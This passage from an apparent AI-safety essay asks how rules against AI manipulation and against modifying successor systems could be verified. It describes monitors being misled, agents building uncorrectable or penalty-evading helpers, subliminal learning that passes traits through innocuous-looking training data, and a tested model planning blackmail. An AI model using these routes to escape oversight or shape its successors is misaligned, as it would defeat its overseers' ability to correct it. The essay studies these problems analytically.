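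This is possible because a random network scrambles its input but loses very little of it. Roughly speaking, a flexible map can compute from the scrambled activations who gave the coin to whom, then produce new activations that happen to make the network output the right name, so the map is doing the task instead of the network. In the same way, an overseer could find a variable for "the customer is frightened" that responds perfectly to every intervention in a network that has learned nothing about fear.

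The proof shows only that such a map exists. It doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn the map from limited data, or that a learned map will work on new inputs. In the experiments, the maps did work on held-out sentences, but these were of the same kind as the sentences used for fitting. Some of the maps might have failed on a different kind of sentence.

The choice of map also affected conclusions about where in a network a computation takes place. Sutter and colleagues trained a small network to detect whether two pairs of items either both matched or both didn't. With linear maps, scores for the algorithms that compare the pairs fell sharply in the third layer, which suggested that the comparisons took place earlier. With flexible maps, the scores were nearly perfect in every layer. One algorithm, which copied the first item, scored about 50 per cent with every map, but further tests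 suggested that the flexible map was still too weak to capture it.

### Several algorithms in one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network's behaviour has a unique explanation. They trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to list every candidate explanation. Several circuits, or parts of a network, reproduced the whole network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms also matched the same network under intervention, and one algorithm could match different parts of it.

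For example, two different programs can compute "exactly one of A and B is true". The first checks whether at least one is true and then excludes the case where both are. The second checks for "A without B" and "B without A", and accepts either. Suppose A is "the customer is lonely", B is "the customer is in debt", and a rule forbids the chatbot to work out whether a customer is both. Only the first program breaks this rule. If both programs fit the network equally well, whether the chatbot is judged to have broken the rule depends on which mapping the overseer chooses, even with a complete record of every activation.

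### Restricting the mapping

The obvious response is to allow only simple mappings, so that the mapping can't perform the computation being attributed to the network. Sutter and colleagues' results give this some support. Their largest Pythia model began to succeed at the task around training step 3,000, but the most flexible mapping scored nearly 100 per cent both before and after that point. Simpler mappings reached that score only as training went on, and linear mappings came close only in the fully trained model. The complexity a mapping needs to succeed is therefore evidence of what a network has learned, even when the score alone is not.

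It also helps to compare the score with a baseline. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people, and the standard analysis found areas of its brain that seemed to respond to human emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that popular methods for explaining trained networks also produce plausible explanations of random networks, and recommends testing every explanation against explicit alternatives. An overseer could fit the same type of map to a trained network and a random one, and take the result seriously only if the trained network scores much higher. The flexible maps on the Pythia models would fail this test.

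Developers already use simple maps. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an Anthropic tool that uses one linear map per layer to read out the concepts a model is representing.

But nobody has a principled way to decide how simple the map should be. There is good evidence that networks store some concepts in non-linear ways, which a linear map would miss. Researchers had the same argument years earlier about probes, small models that predict a concept from activations, and never settled it. Requiring a simple map also doesn't ensure that it tracks the right concept. Christiano and his co-authors had already rejected a penalty on complexity because the human simulator may be the simpler reporter. A linear map could track "the diamond looks safe on camera" perfectly and pass every comparison with a random network.

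### Do single neurons carry one meaning?

The strictest restriction is to use no map and read the network's neurons directly. In Sutter and colleagues' small network, this generally gave the lowest scores. Researchers had largely given up on interpreting single neurons because many seemed to respond to several unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

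Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, argues in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was mostly a mistake. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, and estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B about 90 per cent of these halves have one main job, another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 per cent of neurons, even by its most generous measure.

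Cammarata warns that the new figure depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as a single thing. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Neurons also acquire related uses during training. One first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which contains neither string.

Two other studies from November 2026 offer similar evidence. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), also from Goodfire, tested short descriptions of neurons in a larger Qwen model. Given a description, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from an Anthropic research programme, examined what neurons add to a model's output. In about 1 per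 cent or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An overseer who looked only at what activates this neuron would think it had two functions, but its output is the same in both cases.

Many neurons still have to be read, even when the weakest activations are ignored. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on error to 23 open models. Between the smallest and largest models in the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000, which software can track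 but a person cannot.

If these findings hold up, they remove much of the freedom that makes Sutter and colleagues' result so damaging, because an overseer who reads neurons directly has no map to adjust. They help less with the boundaries of a concept. A neuron that responds mainly to persuasion might also respond to flattery and threats, and a rule against manipulation depends mostly on telling those apart. Shone and Dunlap report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons chosen by their descriptions detect harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A neuron labelled "diamond" may also still respond to the picture in front of the camera.

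### Monitors instead of full explanations

The largest research teams have become less ambitious about explaining whole networks. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported a similar change at Anthropic a year later. The team had hoped to break models down into understandable parts and describe how they work together, but a complete account proved difficult. Tools that turn activations into text have worked better, and Anthropic now bases some of its monitors on them. The team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

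Lindsey also explains why the need is growing. Overseers can often learn what a model is doing by reading its written reasoning, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning out. Monitors that read activations may become the only way to see some of that reasoning. A monitor that catches most violations is well worth having, but it gives weaker protection than a constraint is meant to.

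### When developers rebuild the system

Even a correct mapping applies to only one network. Developers often replace their models, and they can change the design as well as the weights. Cammarata reports that almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1, an older image model, were easy to interpret. After later improvements to the architecture, with no change in the model's size or training data, 99 to 100 per cent were. A different redesign could instead make neurons harder to interpret.

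Some of the neatness may also come from parts of the design other than the neurons. Many recent models contain a router, which sends each token to a few specialized sub-networks. In two such models, inneratom-ai found that neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. The same check has not yet been run on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) says that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the findings apply to those companies' unpublished architectures, but expects at least some of them to carry over.

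A smaller change may do little harm. Shone and Dunlap found that further training tends to reuse the functions neurons already have. The linear translation between two language models kept most of its accuracy on new tasks, which suggests that an overseer could carry a mapping from an old model to its replacement, at least for ordinary text. After a larger redesign, someone would have to refit the mapping and again rule out a human simulator.

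Checking the mapping is even harder when the relevant step happens outside the network. Suppose the shopping chatbot sends each customer's messages to a separate program, which returns an anxiety score between 0 and 1, and the chatbot offers the expensive coat whenever the score is above 0.7. Nothing in the chatbot's activations needs to represent anxiety, so even a perfect mapping of the network would show only a number and a threshold, although the system as a whole uses the customer's anxiety to decide what to sell her.

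If an agent uses a program outside its network, an overseer who knows about the program may detect a concept in it more easily than one hidden in the network's activations, because people can read code and logs. But the mapping then has to cover the network and the program together, and an agent that writes its own tools can add new parts to the system after the overseer has finished checking it.

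## What counts as manipulating a human

An overseer who had mapped the whole shopping chatbot, including the separate program that scores anxiety, would know which facts about a customer the system uses. She would still have to decide whether using them counts as manipulation, and she couldn't settle that by examining the customer's brain.

Honest argument and manipulation both reach a person as light or sound, and both change how her neurons fire. Suppose two customers in exactly the same state of mind read "The discount ends at midnight", and the message is true for one and false for the other. Neither can check when the discount really ends, so their brains could respond identically. In that case, no rule that uses only brain states to decide whether someone was manipulated can be right about both customers, however much neuroscience improves.

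The truth of a message doesn't settle whether it is manipulative either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) mentions evidence that patients choose an operation more often when they hear that 90 per cent survive it than when they hear that 10 per cent die. Both statements are true, and the surgeon has to say one of them first. Philosophers disagree about whether a surgeon who picks the wording to steer the patient is manipulating her. Strong emotion is also an unreliable sign of manipulation, since graphic warnings about smoking appeal to fear and aren't obviously manipulative.

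### A system that orders videos

Harder cases involve systems that have no concept of persuasion. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) warns that recommender systems, the programs that choose what each user of a website sees, may learn to manipulate people without their designers intending it.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, a system puts either cookery or gossip at the top of a user's list of videos each day. It uses the order of the list and her viewing history to predict how long she will watch, and it has no variable for what she believes or wants. At first she watches for 30 minutes when cookery is at the top and 20 when gossip is. A week of gossip gives her a taste for it, and she then watches for 50 minutes whenever it is at the top. The system has learned this pattern from other users' histories.

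| Plan for 30 days | Minutes watched | Minutes if her taste were certain to change on day 8 anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Cookery throughout | 30 × 30 = 900 | 900 |
| Gossip throughout | 7 × 20 + 23 × 50 = 1,290 | 1,290 |
| Cookery for a week, then gossip | 7 × 30 + 7 × 20 + 16 × 50 = 1,150 | 7 × 30 + 23 × 50 = 1,360 |

The last column is for a test of intention described below. A system that looks only one day ahead chooses cookery, while one that plans for the whole month chooses gossip throughout. By day 8 of the gossip, the user wants something she didn't want before. In the system's own terms, the only change is that her viewing history now predicts more minutes.

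"No variable for what she wants" describes the system as its engineers wrote it, but training can produce variables they didn't write. Carroll and colleagues cite agents that learned to play capture-the-flag and developed patterns of neural activity that corresponded to the flag's status. A large network that predicts viewing time might similarly develop something that tracks boredom or craving, but suppose this one hasn't.

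### Influence that gets around reason

Many philosophers describe manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's reasoning. Taken literally, this description covers hypnosis and subliminal messages, but not the video system, whose user reads the titles and decides what to watch. The description also leaves out guilt trips, so it is too narrow for a general rule.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum give a looser definition: "manipulation is hidden influence", meaning influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. The user surely knows that something chooses the order of her videos, but she probably doesn't know that the order is changing her tastes. If that effect is what has to be hidden, the definition covers the system. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people also call nagging and peer pressure manipulative, though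 nobody can fail to notice them.

Other philosophers say manipulation subverts reasoning but needn't bypass it. Massimo Renzo defines it as intentionally interfering with people's efforts to respond to their reasons for action. Claudia Mills says a manipulator offers bad reasons disguised as good ones, knowing they are bad. On Mills's definition, the video system can't manipulate anyone, because it has no opinion about whether reasons are good or bad. Jason Hanna replaces the manipulator's opinion with an objective standard. His standard might cover the system, but someone would have to explain why wanting 50 minutes of gossip is worse than wanting 30 minutes of cookery.

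Michael Klenk's account fits the case more easily. Klenk says that a manipulator "influences negligently", using a method without caring whether it reveals reasons to the other person. The video system always does this because it cannot represent reasons. But it would be just as negligent if cookery videos had produced more viewing time and the user's tastes had never changed. Klenk's definition depends on how the system chooses videos, so a rule based on it would forbid all ranking by predicted viewing time. Some people would welcome that, but it would also forbid a program that sorts recipes by how often people open them.

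Shlomo Cohen doubts that manipulation has necessary and sufficient conditions. He thinks that to call an influence manipulation is to see it as operating a person like a mechanism, a resemblance that comes in degrees. On this view, the level at which the influencer deals with a person is part of what makes an act manipulative. The video system fits the metaphor closely, because it treats its user as a function from lists to minutes. However, one of the features Cohen looks for is an intention to influence someone in this way. He also expects no sharp boundary between manipulation and other influence, so anyone writing a constraint against manipulation would have to choose one, since a constraint needs it.

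Klenk's account concerns the method of influence. The other definitions, except Cohen's, apply at the level of reasons, beliefs and wants. Someone other than the system has to describe its act in those terms before anyone can apply these definitions.

### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues want concepts that engineers can measure. They describe four features that a definition of manipulation might include, and show that each is hard to make precise.

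A system has an *incentive* to influence something if doing so would increase its reward in training. To find incentives, researchers draw a diagram of which variables affect which, then look for a path that runs from the system's decision through the variable in question to its reward. A psychologist's diagram of the video case would have the path

order of videos → what she wants → minutes watched

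so the system has an incentive to change what she wants. A diagram in the system's own variables would have

order of videos → viewing history → minutes watched

and the incentive would be to change her history. Her wants don't appear in it. Both diagrams can predict the same minutes, which makes this another disputed mapping. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their discussion of incentives assumes a single ontology. If an AI system uses a different one, they warn, its planning "may not look recognizably like planning to influence a human's mental state", even when it has that result.

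A system may have an incentive but never act on it, for instance because it had too little training. Carroll and colleagues therefore add *intent*, which a system has if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. The system that plans for a month clearly intends to increase viewing time. Whether it also intends to change the user's taste depends, as in the cave case, on how we describe the act.

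Ward and colleagues proposed a test of whether an agent intends an outcome, in which an overseer guarantees the outcome and checks whether the agent would then be content to act differently. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) applies the test to a game between a defender, who is usually strong but sometimes weak, and an attacker who can't tell which. The defender does best by always defending, and the attacker does best by attacking only if the defender retreats. If the attacker were certain not to attack, the defender would choose the honest policy of retreating when weak, so by this test it intended to prevent the attack.

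In the video case, suppose the user's taste were certain to change on day 8 whatever she watched. The system could then show cookery for the first week and collect 1,360 minutes, more than the 1,290 it gets from gossip throughout. By this test, it showed gossip in the first week in order to change her taste. But the result depends on the alternative. If the alternative is cookery throughout, the test gives the opposite result, because the system would still collect only 900 minutes. The overseer also needs a variable for desire, even though the system doesn't, because she has to specify the change in taste she is guaranteeing. She could set a simulated user's taste on day 8, but not a real user's.

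The system isn't deceiving anyone. Carroll and colleagues report broad agreement that a deceiver intends someone to acquire a belief that the deceiver thinks is false. The gossip may be accurate, and the system has no belief about whether it is. Carroll and colleagues count deception as only one kind of manipulation, since someone can also manipulate with the truth, for example by telling a nervous traveller about real plane crashes to keep her off a flight.

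*Covertness* is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change her. Carroll and colleagues call the influence persuasion if she is aware of it and agrees to it, and coercion if she is aware but doesn't agree. An overseer could ask her whether she is aware of the influence, but she may misunderstand the system, or say yes because the question suggested it.

*Harm* requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, so it is a property of several runs. The user's tastes might have changed anyway. What she would have watched without the system depends on whether the alternative is a random order, the newest videos first, a rival's system or no website at all. Each baseline could give a different answer, and each involves a judgement about which changes in a person are bad. Counting all intentional influence as manipulation would avoid that judgement, but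 it would also classify a program that arranges maths exercises to help students learn more as manipulative.

In the psychologist's diagram, the video system has an incentive to manipulate, and by one comparison it also has the intent. Its influence is probably covert, and whether it is harmful is debatable. Carroll and colleagues don't settle how many of these four features an act needs to count as manipulation.

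They describe a remedy that needs no definition of manipulation. Engineers can make the system plan with a deliberately inaccurate causal model, in which its choices don't affect the user's later state. If the model assumes that a gossip day will always bring 20 minutes, the system predicts 600 minutes from a month of gossip and 900 from cookery, so it chooses cookery. The engineers only have to cut a link between two of the system's own variables, but they need to know which variables represent the user's tastes. The method also prevents changes that people want, such as a gradual introduction to harder recipes, and it can fail at a higher level. Carroll and colleagues note that when a company repeatedly retrains and adjusts a system to increase profits, the whole process may favour long-term manipulation even if the system itself plans only one step ahead.

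### The European ban

European law has prohibited some manipulation by AI systems since 2 February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act, quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, bans systems that use subliminal, deceptive or "purposefully manipulative" techniques, if the aim or the result is a material change for the worse in how a person or group behaves. The techniques must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to, as the law firm Wiggin notes.

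The European Commission adopted guidelines on the manipulation ban and the other bans on 4 February 2025. They are not binding, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices*, but they remain the Commission's published interpretation of the manipulation ban. Latvia's central bank says they don't cover the new prohibitions that the Digital Omnibus amendments brought into force on 2 December 2026.

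The EU AI Act's ban on "purposefully" manipulative techniques may cover even a system that has no concept of people's minds. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), written when the law was still a draft, proposed interpreting "purposefully" through incentive, intent and covertness, the first three of Carroll and colleagues' features. But the Act as passed also covers effects, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that the ban applies even when nobody intends to manipulate. A court could also find a purpose outside the system. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists several possible sources, including the designers' aims, the product's aims and the effects that someone should have foreseen.

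So the missing variable is a weak defence for the video system. The law depends mostly on how people behave and what harm they suffer, which an outsider can study without knowing how the system represents anything. A judge would still have to decide whether ranking by predicted viewing time is a manipulative technique, and whether the harm is significant. After her taste changes, the user watches for 20 minutes more each day than she did on cookery days, or about 120 hours more a year. *Manipulation and the AI Act* argues that such small harms add up, from an afternoon's neglected laundry to years of scrolling.

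Its example, however, is a person who stays on a platform when she doesn't want to. By day 8, the video user wants to stay because the system has changed her wishes, so a test for people acting against their own wishes would no longer flag her.

### What developers tell their models

Claude's constitution describes manipulation as influencing someone's beliefs or actions through "illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency". Claude may share evidence, give well-reasoned arguments and appeal to emotions when the appeal is accurate and relevant, so it could honestly warn someone about smoking. It must never use "persuasion techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases". Anthropic wants honesty to work almost like a hard constraint, though it is not formally one.

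If a company asked Claude to order videos for maximum viewing time, the manipulation clause would apply only awkwardly. It mentions beliefs and actions but not desires. The constitution's honesty rules cover what Claude itself sincerely asserts, and a list of videos asserts very little. When an engineer asks Claude to help build such a system, Claude is supposed to consult its harm-avoidance principles instead. Claude could at least recognize that the plan works by changing what viewers want, and might refuse for that reason, but a small program trained only on viewing histories couldn't recognize this. The clause depends on the model's own grasp of "rational agency", so it can't constrain a system that doesn't understand the concept. Askell and colleagues wrote the constitution for Anthropic's mainline models and say that some specialised models don't fully fit it.

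OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's rules for its models, commits the company not to let them be used for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation, for undermining human autonomy". The commitment covers what customers do with a model as well as what the model says. It would apply to the video case if an OpenAI model did the ranking for many people and the ranking counted as manipulation, which the commitment doesn't define.

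OpenAI replaced that version on 29 October 2026. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, says the new version is organised around five values, one of which is to "facilitate human agency". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the red-line commitments unchanged. He quotes a passage in which OpenAI tells the model to consider how a user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think more carefully, without treating its prediction as the user's decision.

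This suggests asking whether the user of the video system would have agreed on day 1 to become someone who watches gossip for 50 minutes a day. A language model can ask her, but the ranking program can't, and its rankings don't depend on her answer, which isn't in its data. Mowshowitz also reports a new instruction that a model should not get around prohibitions by delegation or indirect action. A language model that wrote the ranking program and left it to run would therefore still be responsible for following the rule.

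### What the experiments can detect

Some manipulation by language models is easy to recognize because the model describes it. In Anthropic's tests of simulated temptations, one model had the right concept and wrote that its plan "could be considered blackmail". If a system doesn't represent its manipulation, a test has to rely on evidence other than the system's own description.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), the largest recent study, reports nine experiments on public policy, finance and health. An ethics board at Google DeepMind oversaw the experiments, which involved 10,101 people from Britain, the United States and India, recruited through online work platforms. In each test of whether the AI changed people's minds, two groups talked to a language model while a control group made the same kind of decision using fixed information cards.

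The researchers measured how often the model used manipulative cues, as a proxy for harm in the process of influence. They also measured how much people's beliefs or behaviour changed compared with the control group, as a proxy for harm in the outcome. Separating the two measures is sensible because a model can use many manipulative phrases without persuading anyone, or change many minds with good evidence.

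Counting cues works at the level of text, so it can find manipulation that the model doesn't represent as manipulation. A model that picked up guilt trips from novels will still produce recognizable ones. But someone has to list the cues first, and the list contains only techniques that people already know. The video system would score zero because it doesn't write anything.

The second measure doesn't require a list. If researchers assigned some users to the video system and others to a chronological feed and followed both groups for a month, they would see the difference in what people watched. An experiment that ended within a week would show only that gossip was less popular. The measure also can't distinguish manipulation from honest persuasion. A chatbot that explained a pension clearly might well change more decisions than an information card, and score higher than a chatbot that frightened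 people to little effect.

Using both measures together doesn't remove the difficulty. If a system changes people's behaviour without any recognized cue, it may have given them good reasons or found a method of manipulation that nobody has described yet, and the data would look the same either way. To tell the two apart, someone would have to examine what the people learned and whether it supports their decisions, which again raises the philosophers' question of what counts as a good reason.

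The experiments could also miss small effects. If all nine were the same size and divided evenly among three groups, each group would contain about 374 people. If half of the control group chose a given option, a difference of less than about 7 percentage points would not stand out from chance in a single experiment. Combining all nine would lower that threshold to about 2.4 points, provided the effect was the same in each. Even the combined experiments could therefore miss a 2-point effect, which in a system with 100 million users would mean changing the decisions of two million people.

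Companies could run much larger tests on their own users, but Carroll and colleagues point out that companies have little reason to publish a demonstration that their product manipulates people, and that outside researchers rarely get access. To partly address disputes about harm, Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people how much time they would like to spend on a site next month, and asking afterwards whether they approve of any change in themselves. In the video case the first question is more informative, because by the end of the month the system may have changed the tastes the user relies on to answer the second. If a company then trained the system to earn the user's approval, the system would have an incentive to change what the user approves of as well.

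## What counts as modifying a successor

A ban on changing an AI system looks easier to apply than a ban on manipulating a person, because engineers can save all of a neural network's weights and later list every number that differs. Nobody can compare a woman's brain in this way before and after a month of watching gossip videos.

Training changes a model, so an AI system that helps train its successor modifies it whenever it does its job. The rule "never modify your successor" therefore has to specify which changes are forbidden. It also has to address changes in behaviour that leave the weights unchanged.

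### Ways to change a later system

Suppose an AI system makes its replacement more likely to resist being switched off. It could do this in at least six ways:

| What the older system changes | Example | Do the successor's stored weights change? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | It overwrites some of the values in the file | Yes |
| An adapter | It trains a small set of extra numbers that the successor adds to its weights | Not the original ones |
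| Training data | It discards examples in which an assistant accepts being switched off | Yes, once somebody runs the training |
| Instructions | It adds "finish every task before you stop" | No |
| Tools | It gives the successor a program for copying itself to other machines | No |
| Surroundings | It leaves notes against shutdown in a folder the successor will read | No |

If "modify" means "alter the stored weights", the rule doesn't apply to the last three rows. The adapter is a borderline case. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to train a model with less compute, keeps the original weights fixed and adds a much smaller set of trained numbers. An inspector who compared only the original weights would find no difference, although the model people use has changed.

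If "modify" means "affect the behaviour of", the rule covers all six rows, but it also forbids correcting a mistake in a manual that the successor will read. Another problem is that the successor may not exist yet when the older system sorts its training data. The inspector then has no earlier version to compare it with, and can only compare it with the models that would have come from sorting the data differently. As with the video system, the verdict may depend on which alternative the inspector picks.

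"Successor" is also ambiguous. It clearly covers a new model that replaces the old one, but it is less clear whether it covers a second copy of the same model with different instructions, a short program that the model writes to finish a job overnight, or another company's model that learns from the first model's published text. If the last counts, a popular chatbot gains a successor whenever someone trains a model on web text that includes its output.

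### Correctable agents that build uncorrectable ones

A rule about successors could require them to keep one property instead of covering every possible change. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to correct it or switch it off. They add that a corrigible agent may create new agents only if those are corrigible too. Without this condition, an agent could obey every shutdown order while a program it had written kept running.

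They examined whether a method called utility indifference, a variation on an idea of Stuart Armstrong's, would produce such an agent. The agent has one function, U_N, that scores its normal work, and another, U_S, that scores how well it shuts down. It takes an action a, and then learns whether the programmers have pressed a shutdown button. Its overall score is

U_N if nobody presses the button

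U_S + f(a) if somebody does

f(a) = (expected U_N without a press) − (expected U_S with a press)

The correction f makes pressing the shutdown button and not pressing it equally valuable to the agent on average, so the agent won't give up anything to change the chance of a press. It will also shut down when told to, because f doesn't depend on what the agent does after the press.

But the method fails for successors. In an example from the paper, the agent writes software to control heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose, with invented numbers, that software which ignores the button is slightly quicker to write:

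| Software | Expected U_N without a press | Expected U_S with a press | f | Score with a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the button | 99 | 0 | 99 | 99 |
| Ignores the button | 100 | −1,000 | 1,100 | 100 |

The agent chooses the software that ignores the button. It loses 1,000 points if the machinery runs away, but f restores all of them. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent makes this choice no matter how little it saves or how bad the result is. If somebody pressed the button, the agent would stop but the machines would keep running.

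Soares and colleagues reject the obvious repair of requiring an agent to keep its successors correctable no matter what. Such an agent, they argue, might use vast resources to keep checking that it could still be shut down. The requirement therefore needs a limit on that effort, and they could not say what the limit should be. It also needs a definition of shutting down. If the agent has half finished a building, stopping every crane at once might endanger people nearby, while taking the building apart safely might require some of the agent to keep running for days.

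They also don't think penalizing the agent for building machines without shutdown buttons would help, because it would look for the nearest unblocked strategy. They compare this to repairing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to counteract the heating coil.

### A helper that escapes the penalty

One can also try to limit an agent's power in general, without mentioning successors. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure an agent's power by how well it could pursue a set of other goals, which can be chosen at random. The penalty for taking action a in state s is

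PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|, summed over the other goals i

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the reward the agent could expect for goal i if it took action a and then pursued goal i as well as possible, and ∅ means doing nothing for one step. The agent then maximizes

R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

where R is the reward for its actual task, λ sets how strict the penalty is, and SCALE(s) is the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅). Gains in power cost as much as losses, since an agent that escapes shutdown has gained power. In small grid worlds, five random goals were enough to make the agent avoid side effects that nobody had described to it, although the simplest version still disabled its off-switch.

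Armstrong and others then found that an agent can avoid the penalty by building a helper. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 when any robot presses a blue button. The penalty uses one other goal, pressing a red button. A reward n steps away counts for 0.9ⁿ. The robot starts eight steps from the red button and passes it on the way to the blue one.

If the robot steps towards the red button, Q is 0.9⁸ = 0.430. If it waits, it will need nine steps, and Q is 0.9⁹ = 0.387. The penalty for the step is the difference, 0.043. With λ at 0.67, the default in Turner and colleagues' experiments, the scaled penalty is 0.67 × 0.043 / 0.387, or about 0.07. Over seven such steps, the scaled penalties total about 0.5, half of what the blue button is worth.

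Suppose the robot builds a helper out of spare parts beside it. Building for one step leaves the robot eight steps from the red button, as waiting would, so Q is 0.387 either way and the penalty is zero. Once the helper is running, the robot does nothing forever, which never incurs a penalty, while the helper walks past the red button and presses the blue one.

The robot has to limit itself for this to work. If the helper were fast and took orders, the robot could have the red button pressed within two steps. Switching the helper on would then raise Q from 0.387 to 0.81 and incur a penalty of 0.42, so the robot programs the helper to ignore the robot's orders. If there are no spare legs, the robot can give the helper its own. Without legs, the robot could no longer reach the red button and Q would fall to zero, so it programs the helper to press the button on request, exactly nine steps later.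 This keeps Q at 0.387, and the robot never makes the request.

The formula correctly gives the robot no increase in power, but it has no term for the helper. To add one, a designer would have to define a helper. Measuring abilities would not distinguish a helper that can only follow a fixed route from a boulder that the robot rolls down a slope onto the blue button, because neither has abilities worth measuring. A designer could instead penalize any increase in anybody's power, but then the robot would have a reason to stop people from getting better at things.

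These examples are small, and a real helper might have to balance hundreds of goals at once. Armstrong expects a very capable agent to manage this in most situations but hasn't proved it. The result also depends on what the penalty compares the present with. If that is a world in which the robot had never acted, the helper is penalized for pressing the red button but not for moving close enough to press it, so the penalty restricts using a power instead of gaining it.

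An older proposal would count the helper's effects. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give an AI system the score U = u − μR, where u measures success at its task, R is its effect on the world and μ sets the weight of the penalty. To measure R, they suggest choosing perhaps billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and comparing how likely each combination of values is with the system on and off. A helper that took over a factory would change some of those probabilities, no matter who built it.

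But a company trains a new model because it wants the model to have large effects. The company would have to exempt those effects from the penalty, and an agent could then use the exemption to avoid the penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein also warn that many low-impact systems might together have a large impact. A hundred systems that each raised the chance of some event by half a percentage point could together raise it by up to 50 points. An agent that modifies itself might also change the part that estimates R.

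Researchers are still developing the penalty on power. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts λ while the agent runs, which gives a guarantee about how often bad outcomes occur in the long run. This guarantee is useful against frequent small accidents but less useful against an agent building an uncontrolled helper, since the agent needs to do so only once.

### A trait passed on through numbers

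All these rules assume that someone can recognize a change to a successor when it happens. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported an effect that makes this doubtful, which they called subliminal learning. *Nature* published their work in 2026. Their main experiment went as follows:

1. They told a language model, the teacher, that it loved owls.
2. They asked the teacher to continue lists of random numbers.
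3. They discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers in the right format.
4. They trained a student, which was a fresh copy of the original model, on the remaining lists. The student never saw the instruction about owls.
5. They asked the student about its favourite animal.

The share of answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano that named owls rose from 12 per cent before training to more than 60 per cent after it. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote computer code or worked through problems step by step, and when the trait was a tendency to misbehave. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) note in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that Cloud and colleagues also had language models examine the lists for the trait, and the models did not find it.

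Suppose a rule forbids an AI system from putting anything into its successor's training data that promotes its own preferences. The system prefers owls, but a reviewer who reads the lists it produced as training data will find nothing about owls or any other animal. Judged by what the data mean, the system has kept the rule, but training on the lists changes the successor's weights so that the successor also prefers owls.

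### Why the student moves towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights, and the teacher takes one small training step. If the student then takes one small step towards imitating the teacher's outputs, it will not move away from what the teacher learned, whatever the inputs.

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, set out a version of the argument. Let L be a measure of error that the teacher's training reduces, such as how rarely the model names owls. The teacher's weights change by d = −ε∇L, a small step in the direction that lowers L fastest. Let J record how much each output on the unrelated input responds to each weight. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about Jd, and the student's imitation step changes its weights by ηJᵀJd, where η is a small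 positive number. The effect on L is

∇L · ηJᵀJd = −(η/ε) × |Jd|²

A square can't be negative, so the student's L can't rise, apart from errors that become negligible for small steps.

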